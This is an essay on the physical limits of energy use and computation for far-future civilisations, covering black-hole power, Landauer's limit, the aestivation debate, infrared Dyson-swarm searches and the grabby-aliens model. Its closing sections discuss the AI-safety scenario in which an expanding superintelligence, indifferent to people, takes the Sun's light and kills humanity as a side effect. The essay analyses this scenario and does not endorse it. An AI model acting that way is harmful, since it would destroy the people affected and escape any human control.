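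Feeding a star to a fast-spinning black hole could therefore yield up to 600 times as much energy as letting it burn. But most matter isn't in stars. In Sandberg and colleagues' inventory of a supercluster, a region containing many groups of galaxies, stars make up 0.8 per cent of the mass. Gas between the galaxies makes up 14 per cent, and dark matter, which astronomers know only from its gravity, makes up 85 per cent. All the light those stars will ever give off is about six millionths of the energy in the supercluster's mass.

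Dark matter might serve as fuel if its particles destroy one another when they meet, as some theories predict. Dark energy makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's energy, but *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* rules it out as a source. Dark energy gives empty space a very faint warmth, but Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that cooling an object enough to absorb this warmth takes more free energy than the warmth returns.

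A civilisation that expects to have black-hole power stations later has less reason to rush to capture starlight with Dyson swarms, because its stars can shine for billions of years and lose less than a thousandth of their mass.

### Limits on how fast energy can flow

Light from the disc limits how fast a black hole can convert matter to energy, by pushing back on the gas falling in. At the Eddington limit, about 1.3 × 10³¹ watts for each solar mass of black hole, this push balances the hole's gravity and the flow stops. The limit is approximate, since gas arriving in a disc can exceed it for a while. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has the mass of four million Suns, so it could supply about 5 × 10³⁷ watts, five times the light output of all the galaxy's stars.

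A civilisation that wanted to convert a hundred billion Suns' worth of matter within a billion years, at 40 per cent efficiency, would need to draw 2 × 10⁴¹ watts. That takes black holes with a combined mass of about 18 billion Suns. The galaxy's central black hole, fed at the Eddington limit, would need about 2.5 billion years to grow that large. At an efficiency of only 5.7 per cent, it would need about 230 million years, because it would swallow far more matter for the same amount of light.

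Getting rid of heat is the next limit, because a cold radiator has to be enormous. The table shows how large a sphere must be to radiate the Sun's entire output at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Time for a signal to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
| 30 K | 170 | 2 days |
| 4 K | 11,000 | 4 months |

The last column matters for any computation in which each step needs results from everywhere else. Sandberg and colleagues consider a computer the size of a supercluster, which a message would take 326 million years to cross. Such a computer could still run a great many separate minds, or any other computation whose parts rarely need to communicate.

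Bringing everything closer together would shorten the delays, but too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. This happens when the mass fits within a radius of 3 kilometres per solar mass. That radius grows in proportion to mass, while the radius of a ball of fixed density grows only with the cube root of its mass, so a large enough ball collapses however low its density. A ball of water would collapse at about 140 million solar masses. Stored energy also has mass, so it counts towards the total.

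### What a joule buys

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. Erasing it means putting it into a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. The heat this requires is the entropy gained times the surroundings' temperature T, so erasing the cell releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is Landauer's limit.

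Erasing one bit at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the same limit as 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). At 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the minimum is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the same energy can erase 110 times as many bits.

The forum post *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* divides the Sun's output by the second figure and gets 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ bits per second. But a computer at exactly the temperature of the sky couldn't lose any heat to it, so reaching this rate would require an infinitely large radiator. One commenter calculates that even at 4 K the sphere would need a radius of 0.15 light years. Allowing for heat absorbed from the sky raises the radius to 0.17 light years, the figure the table is based on.

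The post originally presented its result as an upper limit. The author later called it a lower bound, after readers pointed out that Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation reversibly. Such a computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation in reverse to clear its memory. In principle, it only has to use up the blank memory that holds the inputs and the answer.

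Real computers also make errors. Heat sometimes flips a bit, and so does quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. An error-correcting code can find and restore the flipped bit, but the record of which bit flipped is random information that takes up memory. The computer eventually has to erase that record, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. If it erases one bit for every million steps, a joule can power a million times as many steps as it could if every step erased a bit, but the number is still finite.

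There is also a cost for speed. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that pushing a reversible computation forward creates something like friction, which falls as each step takes longer. If errors occur at a constant rate in time, slower steps also collect more of them. With a step time τ, the entropy produced per step is

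A/τ + Bτ

where A measures friction and B the error rate. It is lowest at τ = √(A/B). So a civilisation short of fuel has an ideal computing speed, and going slower than that wastes fuel just as going faster does.

Quantum mechanics allows computers to run far faster than anyone could cool them. A system can take at most 6 × 10³³ steps a second for each joule it contains, and these steps need not use up the energy. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives such limits from a few constants of nature, including the speed of light and Planck's constant.

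### Bostrom's estimate

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing the reachable universe could support. A reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 8*, summarises the result as at least about 10⁸⁵ operations. It comes from multiplying three numbers:

10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations per second per star × 10¹⁸ seconds

The number of stars assumes that probes travel at close to the speed of light and meet no other civilisation. The number of operations assumes that a Dyson swarm around each star powers the computers, and the last number is how long a typical star shines. A Sun-like star's output divided by Landauer's limit at 300 K is 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, so the operations figure in effect assumes near-perfect irreversible computers at room temperature. Bostrom assumes that emulating a human brain takes 10¹⁸ operations a second. A century of emulated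 life then takes about 10²⁷ operations, so the total would support some 10⁵⁸ lives.

He calls this a lower bound because it leaves out reversible computing, colder computers and every fuel except starlight. The bound is on what physics allows, so a civilisation could still achieve less. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes four times as many stars but about 10⁴² operations a second for each, which lowers the total by a factor of 25,000. Both totals are so large that an error in them makes little difference to arguments about the size of the future, unless the true figure is zero.

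### Waiting for a colder sky

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, so Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should collect its resources early, then stay mostly inactive until the universe has cooled. They call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through the summer, and propose it as an explanation for why we see no aliens.

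As space stretches, the background radiation cools in proportion, down to a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K set by the faint warmth that dark energy gives to empty space. To reach that floor, the temperature has to fall by a factor of 10³⁰, so space has to stretch by the same factor. At the universe's eventual rate of expansion, space stretches by a factor of e (about 2.718) every 17.3 billion years. The natural logarithm of 10³⁰ is about 69, so the cooling takes 69 of these periods, or about 1.2 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion.

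If a joule in the far future can power 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can now, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computing then than the whole observable universe could today. This is also why they see little use in starting early. The number of erasures a joule can power doubles every 12 billion years, so a joule used near the end of the wait powers vastly more of them than one used near the beginning.

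The gain of 10³⁰ is much harder to get than the temperature of the sky suggests, because the computer warms itself. For a sphere of radius r using power P, far out in a sky at the floor temperature T_floor, Sandberg and colleagues give

T = [P / (4πσr²) + T_floor⁴]^(1/4)

where σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Unless P is extremely small, the first term decides the result, and the total computing from a fixed stock of energy then varies as P^(−1/4). Using a ten-thousandth of the power gives only ten times as much computing.

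They apply this to a civilisation that turns a large part of a supercluster's ordinary matter into energy and has a radiator the size of the supercluster. The next table uses their figures, except that the first row lists about 10⁹⁰ erasures, the value their formula gives, instead of the 10⁸⁰ they print.

| Working temperature | Time to use up the fuel | Erasures | Gain over 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
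| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10¹³² years | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

The first row assumes that protons decay after about 10³³ years, destroying all ordinary matter. Nobody has seen a proton decay, but some theories predict it. If it happens, a civilisation with the largest radiator in the example gains a factor of several hundred thousand from the cold. To gain a factor of 10³⁰, it would have to pause for a hundred quadrillion years after every erasure.

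At 2.7 K, the same fuel, all from one supercluster, would be enough for about 7 × 10⁸⁴ erasures. This is close to Bostrom's total for the starlight of the whole reachable universe. Even without waiting for the universe to cool, converting matter into energy efficiently makes up for the loss of nearly all the other galaxies.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett and colleagues think the argument for waiting rests on a mistake about where waste has to go. They express the argument as a small model in which a memory tape slowly fills with random bits from errors. A machine erases the bits using a store of energy and releases heat into the sky, which cools over time. Waiting does help in this model, because erasing N bits takes NkT ln 2 joules, where T is the sky's temperature, so the store lasts longer when the sky is colder.

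The result depends on the store being able to supply a great deal of work but unable to absorb any entropy. Real matter, such as planets, stars and gas clouds, can absorb entropy because it is far from its maximum entropy. One bit of this unused room for entropy, which physicists call negentropy, is enough to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Suppose a civilisation has two large blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 200 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. It runs a perfect heat engine between them and uses the work to clear its memory, pushing the entropy from the memory into the cooler block. All the energy stays in the blocks, so they end up at 300 K. Their entropy has risen by

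1,000 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)) = 118 joules per kelvin

Dividing by k ln 2 gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The civilisation gets the same number whether it runs the engine today, with the sky at 2.7 K, or a trillion years from now, because it releases nothing into space.

Once the two blocks are at the same temperature, they can do no more work on each other. Only the difference between them and the sky is left, and now waiting does help. For an object of heat capacity C at temperature T_R and a sky at T, Bennett and colleagues find that the number of bits the civilisation can erase is

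N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

With T_R at 300 K and the sky at 2.7 K, the bracket is about 105. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.027 K, it is about 11,100. A civilisation that uses the temperature difference immediately can't make up the loss later, because its metal is then already at 2.7 K. Cooling the metal along with the sky to 0.027 K, in a hundred small steps, adds only about 0.1 to the bracket in total.

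Even at this stage the civilisation has an alternative to waiting. It can build an insulated box around some empty space, trapping the background radiation inside, and store entropy in it. Because the trapped radiation stays under its control, it can reverse the process later and lose nothing. It can keep doing this as long as it has access to matter for more boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting is worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to the same temperature. The cooling sky gives it an extra reason to expand, since even cold, used-up matter becomes valuable.

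They also correct Sandberg and colleagues' smaller claim that cooling a computer below its surroundings always wastes energy. A perfect refrigerator can run backwards as an engine and return the work that drove it, so a civilisation can have cold computers, with fewer errors, long before the sky is cold. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a note that a very large black hole is already much colder than the sky. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, and they estimate that the sky won't be colder than that for another 520 billion years.

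The rebuttal by Bennett and colleagues shows that careful computing now doesn't reduce what a civilisation can do later. A commenter on the post about the Solar System reads too much into this, taking it to mean that a civilisation can have the full benefit of the cold without waiting. The rebuttal doesn't show that the last and largest share of that benefit is available now, because that share comes from the difference between the civilisation's matter and a very cold sky.

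Their argument also depends on nearly perfect machines. A Dyson swarm that radiates heat at 300 K loses its entropy to photons that nobody will ever catch, which is exactly the loss Sandberg and colleagues warned about. Both sides also treat the sky simply as something that gets colder. Bennett and colleagues admit that a real expanding universe might behave differently, that no insulation is perfect, and that they don't know whether waiting would still bring a gain in a more realistic model.

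### Whether computing could go on for ever

In 1979 Freeman Dyson asked whether a civilisation with a finite store of energy could live for an infinite time. He assumed that a creature's life depends on how it is organised, not what it is made of, and that a colder copy of it would live the same life more slowly. At half the temperature, the copy thinks at half the speed and each thought takes half as much energy. Its rate of experience is therefore proportional to its temperature, T, and its rate of energy use is proportional to T².

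Cooling down steadily doesn't work for ever, because a body can't always get rid of its heat. Dyson found that the heat it can radiate falls as T³, faster than the T² it produces. His solution was to hibernate, so that the creature is active for only a fraction of the time and radiates continuously. Suppose that this fraction is proportional to T, and that T falls with time as t^(−p). Then

total experience = ∫ t^(−2p) dt and total energy = ∫ t^(−3p) dt

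The first integral, the creature's total experience, grows without limit if p is at most 1/2. The second, its total energy use, stays finite if p is more than 1/3. With p = 0.4, each time the creature's age grows by a factor of 100,000, its total experience grows tenfold and it uses nine tenths of its remaining energy, so the energy never runs out.

Krauss and Starkman object that a finite store of energy can't power an infinite number of thoughts in a universe like ours, because dark energy keeps space above a minimum temperature and each thought therefore uses at least a minimum amount of energy. They also argue that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe, since matter thins out faster than machines could gather it.

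They also argue against hibernation itself. The sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break when nobody is awake to repair it. A finite machine also has a finite number of states, so it must either erase old memories, which uses energy, or repeat itself endlessly, which they wouldn't call life.

Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson accepted the point about dark energy but replied that his central argument survives if the computers are analogue. An analogue computer stores information in quantities that vary continuously, so its states are harder to count. But analogue hardware doesn't make empty space any colder. If dark energy stays constant, Krauss and Starkman are right that the total is finite. If it fades away, Dyson's scheme has a chance again, though their arguments about the energy supply and the alarm clock would still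 apply. Krauss and Starkman put the limit at more than 10⁵⁰ years, so it wouldn't affect any decision people face today.

### A plan for the next 10³² years

A civilisation that took the case for waiting at face value might follow a plan like this.

| Stage | When | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | The first 2 billion years | Launches probes at 90% of light speed and settles the nearby galaxies |
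| Beam home | 2 to 20 billion years | Feeds other galaxies to black holes and sends the energy back as laser light |
| Store | The same period | Puts up to 10⁶⁶ joules into antimatter or spinning black holes |
| Wait | Until about a trillion years | Stays nearly idle while the sky cools |
| Spend | Until about 10³² years | Computes slowly until the fuel or its protons run out |

The rebuttal by Bennett and colleagues strengthens the case for gathering. Beaming the energy home is harder to justify. Suppose the galaxies that send energy lie within 5 billion light years, about 3 per cent of the reachable volume. Light from the edge of that region would lose about half its energy on the way, because expanding space stretches it. A civilisation that only wanted to do as much computing as possible would do better to let each galaxy use its own fuel. Beaming makes sense if the civilisation wants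 one connected society, or doesn't trust distant colonies to do as it wishes.

Storing the energy brings further losses. Spinning black holes would return at most 29 per cent of their mass as energy. Antimatter releases all its energy when it meets matter, but about half of this escapes as neutrinos unless engineers find a way to prevent this. A store of 10⁶⁶ joules would also have the mass of nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ Suns, enough to form a black hole 1.7 million light years in radius, so the civilisation would have to spread its fuel over a region far larger than the Milky Way.

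The trillion-year wait is the weakest part. Using 10⁶⁶ joules over 10³² years takes an average power of about 3 × 10²⁶ watts, close to the Sun's output. To radiate that much heat, a radiator as large as the Milky Way would have to run at about 0.007 K, and one the size of a supercluster at about 0.0001 K. The sky will be colder than the smaller radiator after about 100 billion years and colder than the larger one after about 175 billion, and beyond that a colder sky hardly helps. The larger radiator would allow about 10⁹³ erasures, far fewer than the 10¹⁰⁰ or more one might expect from the temperature of the sky alone.

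By Bennett and colleagues' reasoning, the civilisation could also compute reversibly while it waits, putting its waste into matter it controls, as long as it kept the final difference between its matter and the sky for later. If its computers were far from perfect, the original argument for waiting would partly apply again, and the civilisation would have to choose between using fuel now and using it more efficiently later.

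### Gathering early and spending early

The four meanings of "maximise" lead to different timetables. A civilisation that wants the greatest *reach* should launch its probes early, because about three galaxies leave the reachable region every year. One that wants the largest *stock* should do the same, though it needn't hurry to put out its stars. One that wants the most *power* should feed its black holes as fast as the Eddington limit allows, and could use up most of a galaxy in a few billion years. One that wants the greatest *yield* should also gather fuel early, but then use it at the rate that wastes least, which might mean running on less power than one star gives off while controlling a million galaxies.

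Stored fuel can power more computing as the sky cools. Until the computer's own heat becomes the limit, the amount grows by a factor of e every 17.3 billion years, or about 6 per cent every billion years. A civilisation that wants as much computing as possible should therefore save its fuel while the chance of losing it is below about 6 per cent per billion years, and start using it if the chance is higher. A single authority with no rivals might keep the risk that low. Colonies in Hanson's race, where whoever arrives first takes what is there, almost certainly couldn't, so they would have good reason to burn their fuel while they still had it.

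## What searches of the sky say about large energy users

Colonies that burn their fuel quickly would be hard to hide, because a civilisation that captures much of a galaxy's starlight must release that energy as heat. Astronomers have searched more than 100,000 galaxies and about five million nearby stars for this heat and have not confirmed a single case. Nobody knows how many civilisations there are to find, so it is unclear how strongly this result counts against the idea that civilisations maximise their energy use.

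### Where the heat would appear

The larger a complete Dyson swarm is, the cooler it runs. Around a star like the Sun, its temperature is about

T = 394 K / √r

where r is the swarm's radius in Earth–Sun distances. A swarm at 300 K shines most brightly at a wavelength of 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), in the mid-infrared, and one at 30 K at about 100 micrometres. Around a dimmer star, a smaller swarm reaches the same temperature. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) works through the combinations for hosts from white dwarfs to red dwarfs.

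Most searches rely on WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths, the longest being 22 micrometres. It is best at finding swarms with temperatures of a few hundred kelvin. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that waste heat would be fairly warm if builders were short of construction material, but much colder if they mainly wanted their energy to last over cosmic time. In the colder case, astronomers would do better to search at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio. Searches so far therefore mostly test for civilisations that use a lot of power now, and could easily miss one trying to get the most from its fuel.

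### Searching galaxies

Dust is the main difficulty for these searches, because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared. Galaxies that are forming many stars are full of dust, and so are the surroundings of some giant black holes.

The third paper in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, from 2015, picked out the reddest of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that appear as more than points of light in WISE images. It found some galaxies that were unusually bright in infrared, including red spirals that form few new stars, but no confirmed civilisation. Because naturally dusty galaxies have the same colours as galaxies with energy-collecting swarms, the survey could only set upper limits of 50 to 80 per cent on the share of a galaxy's starlight that a civilisation could be using.

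The fifth paper in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, from August 2026, examines far fewer galaxies in much more detail. For each of 129 nearby galaxies, the team fitted a model of the stars, dust and central black hole to the brightness at 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm built by aliens would dim the visible and ultraviolet light by as much energy as it added in the infrared, so extra infrared alone isn't enough to indicate one. Adding a swarm to the model didn't improve the fit for any of the 129 galaxies.

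The team also tested whether the method could detect swarms if they were there. They added simulated waste heat at 300 K to the data for every galaxy, at levels from 0 to 50 per cent of the starlight, and ran the analysis again. In old galaxies with little dust, the method detected half of the swarms that captured 4 to 5 per cent of the light. In spirals that were forming stars, swarms had to capture about 20 per cent to be detected at the same rate. At 25 per cent, the method detected the swarms in 112 of the 129 galaxies. If 2.6 per cent of galaxies had swarms of that size, the chance of finding none would be 0.974¹¹², or about 5 per cent, so the team gives 2.6 per cent as its upper limit.

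Dust can easily be mistaken for a swarm, as in the spiral galaxy M77. The galaxy's central black hole heats the dust around it, and a model with a swarm capturing 18 per cent of the starlight fits the infrared data about as well as a model with only dust. Excluding the centre lowered the estimate for the rest of the galaxy to 10 per cent, with errors large enough that the true figure could be zero.

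The fifth Ĝ paper also reviews two broader searches. In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for entire galaxies hidden behind screens only slightly warmer than the background radiation. He found none among roughly three million, but his search would have missed a civilisation that captured half its galaxy's starlight or ran its machines at room temperature. Huang and colleagues (2026) report limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of the starlight for about 20,000 galaxies. These limits assume a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, and the search leaves out the galaxies whose colours most resemble those of a galaxy with swarms.

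### Seven candidate stars

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for partial swarms around single stars. They combined three sky surveys covering about five million stars within 1,000 light years, discarded candidates with a known natural explanation, and were left with seven red dwarfs. If these stars do have swarms, the best fits put the swarms at 100 to 275 K, giving off 7 to 17 per cent as much light as their stars.

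*Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) then studied the stars themselves and found that they are ordinary red dwarfs. Dust from colliding planets could produce the infrared light, but the only red dwarfs known to have such bright dust show signs of youth that these stars lack.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, explained two of the seven cases using the James Webb Space Telescope. In both, the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy that happens to appear about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from the star. WISE blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it had recorded the star and the galaxy as one object. A swarm at the estimated temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it would have appeared to Webb as a single point.

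Suazo and colleagues had considered this possibility and expected it to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy close behind them. They applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths and got two or three coincidences. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding its light. Applied to all five million stars, the rate gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too many, since other checks would have caught some of the galaxies, but the calculation shows how the original estimate could be far too low.

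Five of the seven Dyson sphere candidates remain, and they don't look promising. In most of the seven, the infrared light is slightly off-centre from the star, as expected if it comes from a background galaxy. Of the two stars already explained by Webb telescope observations, one showed no such offset and the other only weak evidence of one, so a candidate without an offset could still have a background galaxy behind it. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate by Andrew Blain that one rare type of dusty galaxy is numerous enough to explain all seven. Published counts of such galaxies are far too low for that, but they include only brighter ones.

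### What finding nothing rules out

Suppose someone starts with even odds on a strong claim: every technological civilisation ends up capturing nearly all the light of its galaxy. If one galaxy in g has had a civilisation for long enough, and the claim is true, the chance of finding nothing in N galaxies is

L = (1 − 1/g)^N

In this simple model, a search is certain to find nothing if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing should therefore lower belief in the claim from 1/2 to L/(1 + L). The table gives the result for the 112 galaxies in which the detailed search could have detected a large swarm, and for a survey of 100,000 galaxies that would detect one with nearly all its light captured.

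| One civilisation in every | Belief after 112 galaxies | Belief after 100,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 galaxies | under 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 100 galaxies | 24% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 galaxies | 49.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 million galaxies | 50.0% | 47.5% |

The result is very strong evidence against the claim if civilisations are common, but almost irrelevant if they are rare. Someone who doesn't know which is true has to revise both beliefs. Suppose they start with even odds on the claim and, independently, even odds between one civilisation per hundred galaxies and one per hundred million. The large survey rules out only the case in which civilisations are common and capture everything. The other three combinations remain equally likely, so belief in the claim falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and belief that civilisations are rare rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With the same even odds on the claim,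 someone already 90 per cent sure that civilisations are rare should lower their belief in it only to 47 per cent, while someone 90 per cent sure that they are common should lower it to 9 per cent.

A more modest claim, that only some civilisations capture their galaxies, is harder to test because the survey limits only the product of how often civilisations arise and what share of them capture their galaxies. That product is probably below about 3 in 100,000 galaxies. One civilisation per 1,000 galaxies, with 1 in 100 expanding, fits this limit as well as one per 100,000 galaxies, with all of them expanding.

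This makes the null result hardest to reconcile with the view that physics forces civilisations up the Kardashev scale. If the climb is "not optional", as Han and colleagues put it, nearly all lasting civilisations should make it, so the view fits the null result only if such civilisations are very rare. The null result is weaker evidence against the arguments from competition and planning, because they allow for exceptions. Hanson's racing colonists would also leave most starlight uncaptured, so the surveys might miss them even if they had spread across their whole galaxy.

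### The missing visitors

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that something travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that no civilisation able to settle the galaxy exists, because it would have reached us by now. Vidal and colleagues reply that people have barely searched the Earth or the solar system for old probes. This is a good reply about small, inactive probes, but a civilisation that had taken the Sun's light or dismantled the planets would be hard to overlook.

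People could only have evolved somewhere that no galaxy-spanning civilisation had already used up, so they would see an untouched solar system however common expansion is elsewhere. The best-known attempt to account for this is the grabby aliens model.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson, 2021) starts from the puzzle that humanity looks surprisingly early. Suppose advanced life has to get through n "hard steps", each very unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance that all of them have happened by time t then rises in proportion to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable a thousand times as long has 10¹⁸ times the chance of producing advanced life. Red dwarfs can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future.

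Their explanation is that there is a deadline. "Loud" or "grabby" civilisations expand, visibly change the regions they hold, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, nobody new can appear, so newcomers like humanity have to be early. The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | How Hanson and colleagues fit it |
|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | From the timing of events in the Earth's history |
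| How often grabby civilisations appear | By assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when they arise |
| Speed of expansion | From the fact that we don't see them |

The first fit uses the fact that when n hard steps all happen on a planet, they divide its habitable life, on average, into n + 1 equal parts. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another billion. If that last billion is one of the equal parts, there were four or five steps. Hanson and colleagues allow for three to twelve.

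The third fit depends on a selection effect. A civilisation's light reaches a place before its colonists do. If the colonists travel at a fraction s of light speed, they already hold s³ of the volume the light has reached, ignoring the expansion of space. At 10 per cent of light speed, they hold only a thousandth of that volume, so nearly everyone in it could see them. At 90 per cent, they hold 73 per cent, which leaves only 27 per cent where new civilisations could arise and see them coming. An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if expansion is fast.

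These fits imply that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants also expand, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Such civilisations are so far apart that a search of 100,000 nearby galaxies would probably find none.

The model's weakest point is its premise that humanity appeared early, which is true only if planets around long-lived stars can produce advanced life. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) notes that red dwarfs flare violently and that their habitable planets tend to keep one side always facing the star. The Webb telescope's first searches for atmospheres on two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 have not been very promising either. About 53 per cent of nearby stars more like the Sun are older than it is, so the Sun's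 age is unremarkable. If life needs a star of that kind, humanity's timing is much less puzzling.

The second parameter is also open to dispute, because Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating humanity as a typical new grabby civilisation, though humanity isn't one yet and may never be. They also estimate the speed of expansion from the empty sky, so they can't count the empty sky again as evidence that the model is right. They do predict large circular arcs in the sky if expansion is slower and subtler, so that case would be testable.

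### What a visible rival would cost

Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers what it would mean if astronomers found such a civilisation. He expects large groups of altered galaxies to be found more often than single ones, because a civilisation able to fill one galaxy could probably reach the next. In his model, whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it, and our civilisation and the observed one expand at the same constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass.

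Suppose humanity saw a rival 3 billion light years away starting to expand, and began its own expansion at once. The rival would already hold a large region, because its light would have taken so long to reach us. The next table, calculated from Olson's formula, shows what would be left for humanity.

| Speed of both | Share of the volume humanity would otherwise reach | Volume, compared with the 75% case |
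|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 35% | 63% |
| 75% | 16% | 100% |
| 90% | 6% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 9% |

Faster ships increase the volume left to humanity up to about 75 per cent of light speed. Beyond that, humanity loses more to the rival's head start than it gains from its own extra speed. The rival's distance matters much less. At most speeds, the volume left to humanity would differ by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light years away. Two rivals, each 3 billion light years away and in directions at right angles to each other, would enclose humanity on every side if everyone travelled faster than about 76 per cent of light speed.

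Olson also argues that even if most alien species had no wish to expand, one carelessly designed superintelligence might, and that such accidents could be among the largest visible things in the universe. Some people suggest that the sky is empty because civilisations usually build an AI that destroys them, but this explanation works only if the AI then stays at home or dies out too. An AI that went on to gather resources would be as visible as its makers could have been.

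### The mundane alternative

Civilisations may be fairly common but never become powerful enough to see. Corbet calls this "radical mundanity" and proposes that technology levels off far below Type II, with a modest number of civilisations in the Milky Way near that limit. "Modest" means many more than one and many fewer than ten billion, and Corbet settles on about 100,000, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

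Present-day searches for waste heat can detect a civilisation in another galaxy only if it uses the energy of many stars. The fifth Ĝ paper estimates that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, could confidently detect humanity with the same method only after people had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light years.

Corbet's evidence that technology levels off is thin. It includes signs that research papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, slower progress in computer chips, and a fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. But world energy use has roughly quadrupled since 1965. Corbet also expects that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, it would change the virtual world far more than the physical one, whereas the plans for dismantling Mercury assume that machines will do the building. Gurovich likewise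 explains the null results by arguing that Type II is unreachable, partly because exponential growth would run into waste-heat limits. But those limits apply to a planet, and collectors around a star can radiate their heat into space.

A harder problem is that slow expansion doesn't need power. Corbet accepts that probes could reach the nearest stars with technology not far beyond today's. Corbet suggests that civilisations hold back because they fear what self-replicating probes might become, and because they get bored after finding that their neighbours are much like themselves. Hanson's objection that one exception is enough applies here too. Fear and boredom, unlike a physical limit, might not affect every civilisation, and 100,000 civilisations give many chances for an exception. Corbet concedes that this may be the weakest part of the argument.

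### What it means for a civilisation from Earth

Searches for waste heat alone can't show why we have found no civilisation using a galaxy's energy. One possibility is that life or intelligence hardly ever gets started. We have already passed that obstacle, so in that case the lack of detections gives no reason to think that a civilisation from Earth would stop growing. The other possibility is that many civilisations reach our stage but none goes on to use a galaxy's energy. Something would then usually stop them, and it would probably stop us too.

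A radio signal from a civilisation like ours elsewhere in the Milky Way would suggest that such civilisations are common, and would nearly rule out the idea that they all go on to capture their galaxies. Finding only microbes on another planet would be much weaker evidence against that idea, since intelligence could still rarely evolve.

The lack of detections is poor evidence about whether a powerful AI would spread across the stars. The sky would look the same if no such AI had yet arisen within view, so we can't conclude that one would leave the stars alone. The lack of detections also doesn't show that expansion between the stars is impossible.

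## Whether an expanding AI would leave Earth its sunlight

We can't learn from the sky whether an AI built on Earth would expand, but writers on AI safety have asked what would happen to people if one did. They imagine a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every task, that is indifferent to people. It might shade or overheat the Earth while gathering energy and kill everyone as a side effect. Some supporters of effective accelerationism reply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. The best-known answer to them comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

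### A gap in the swarm

If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share of the Sun's light that hits the Earth is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

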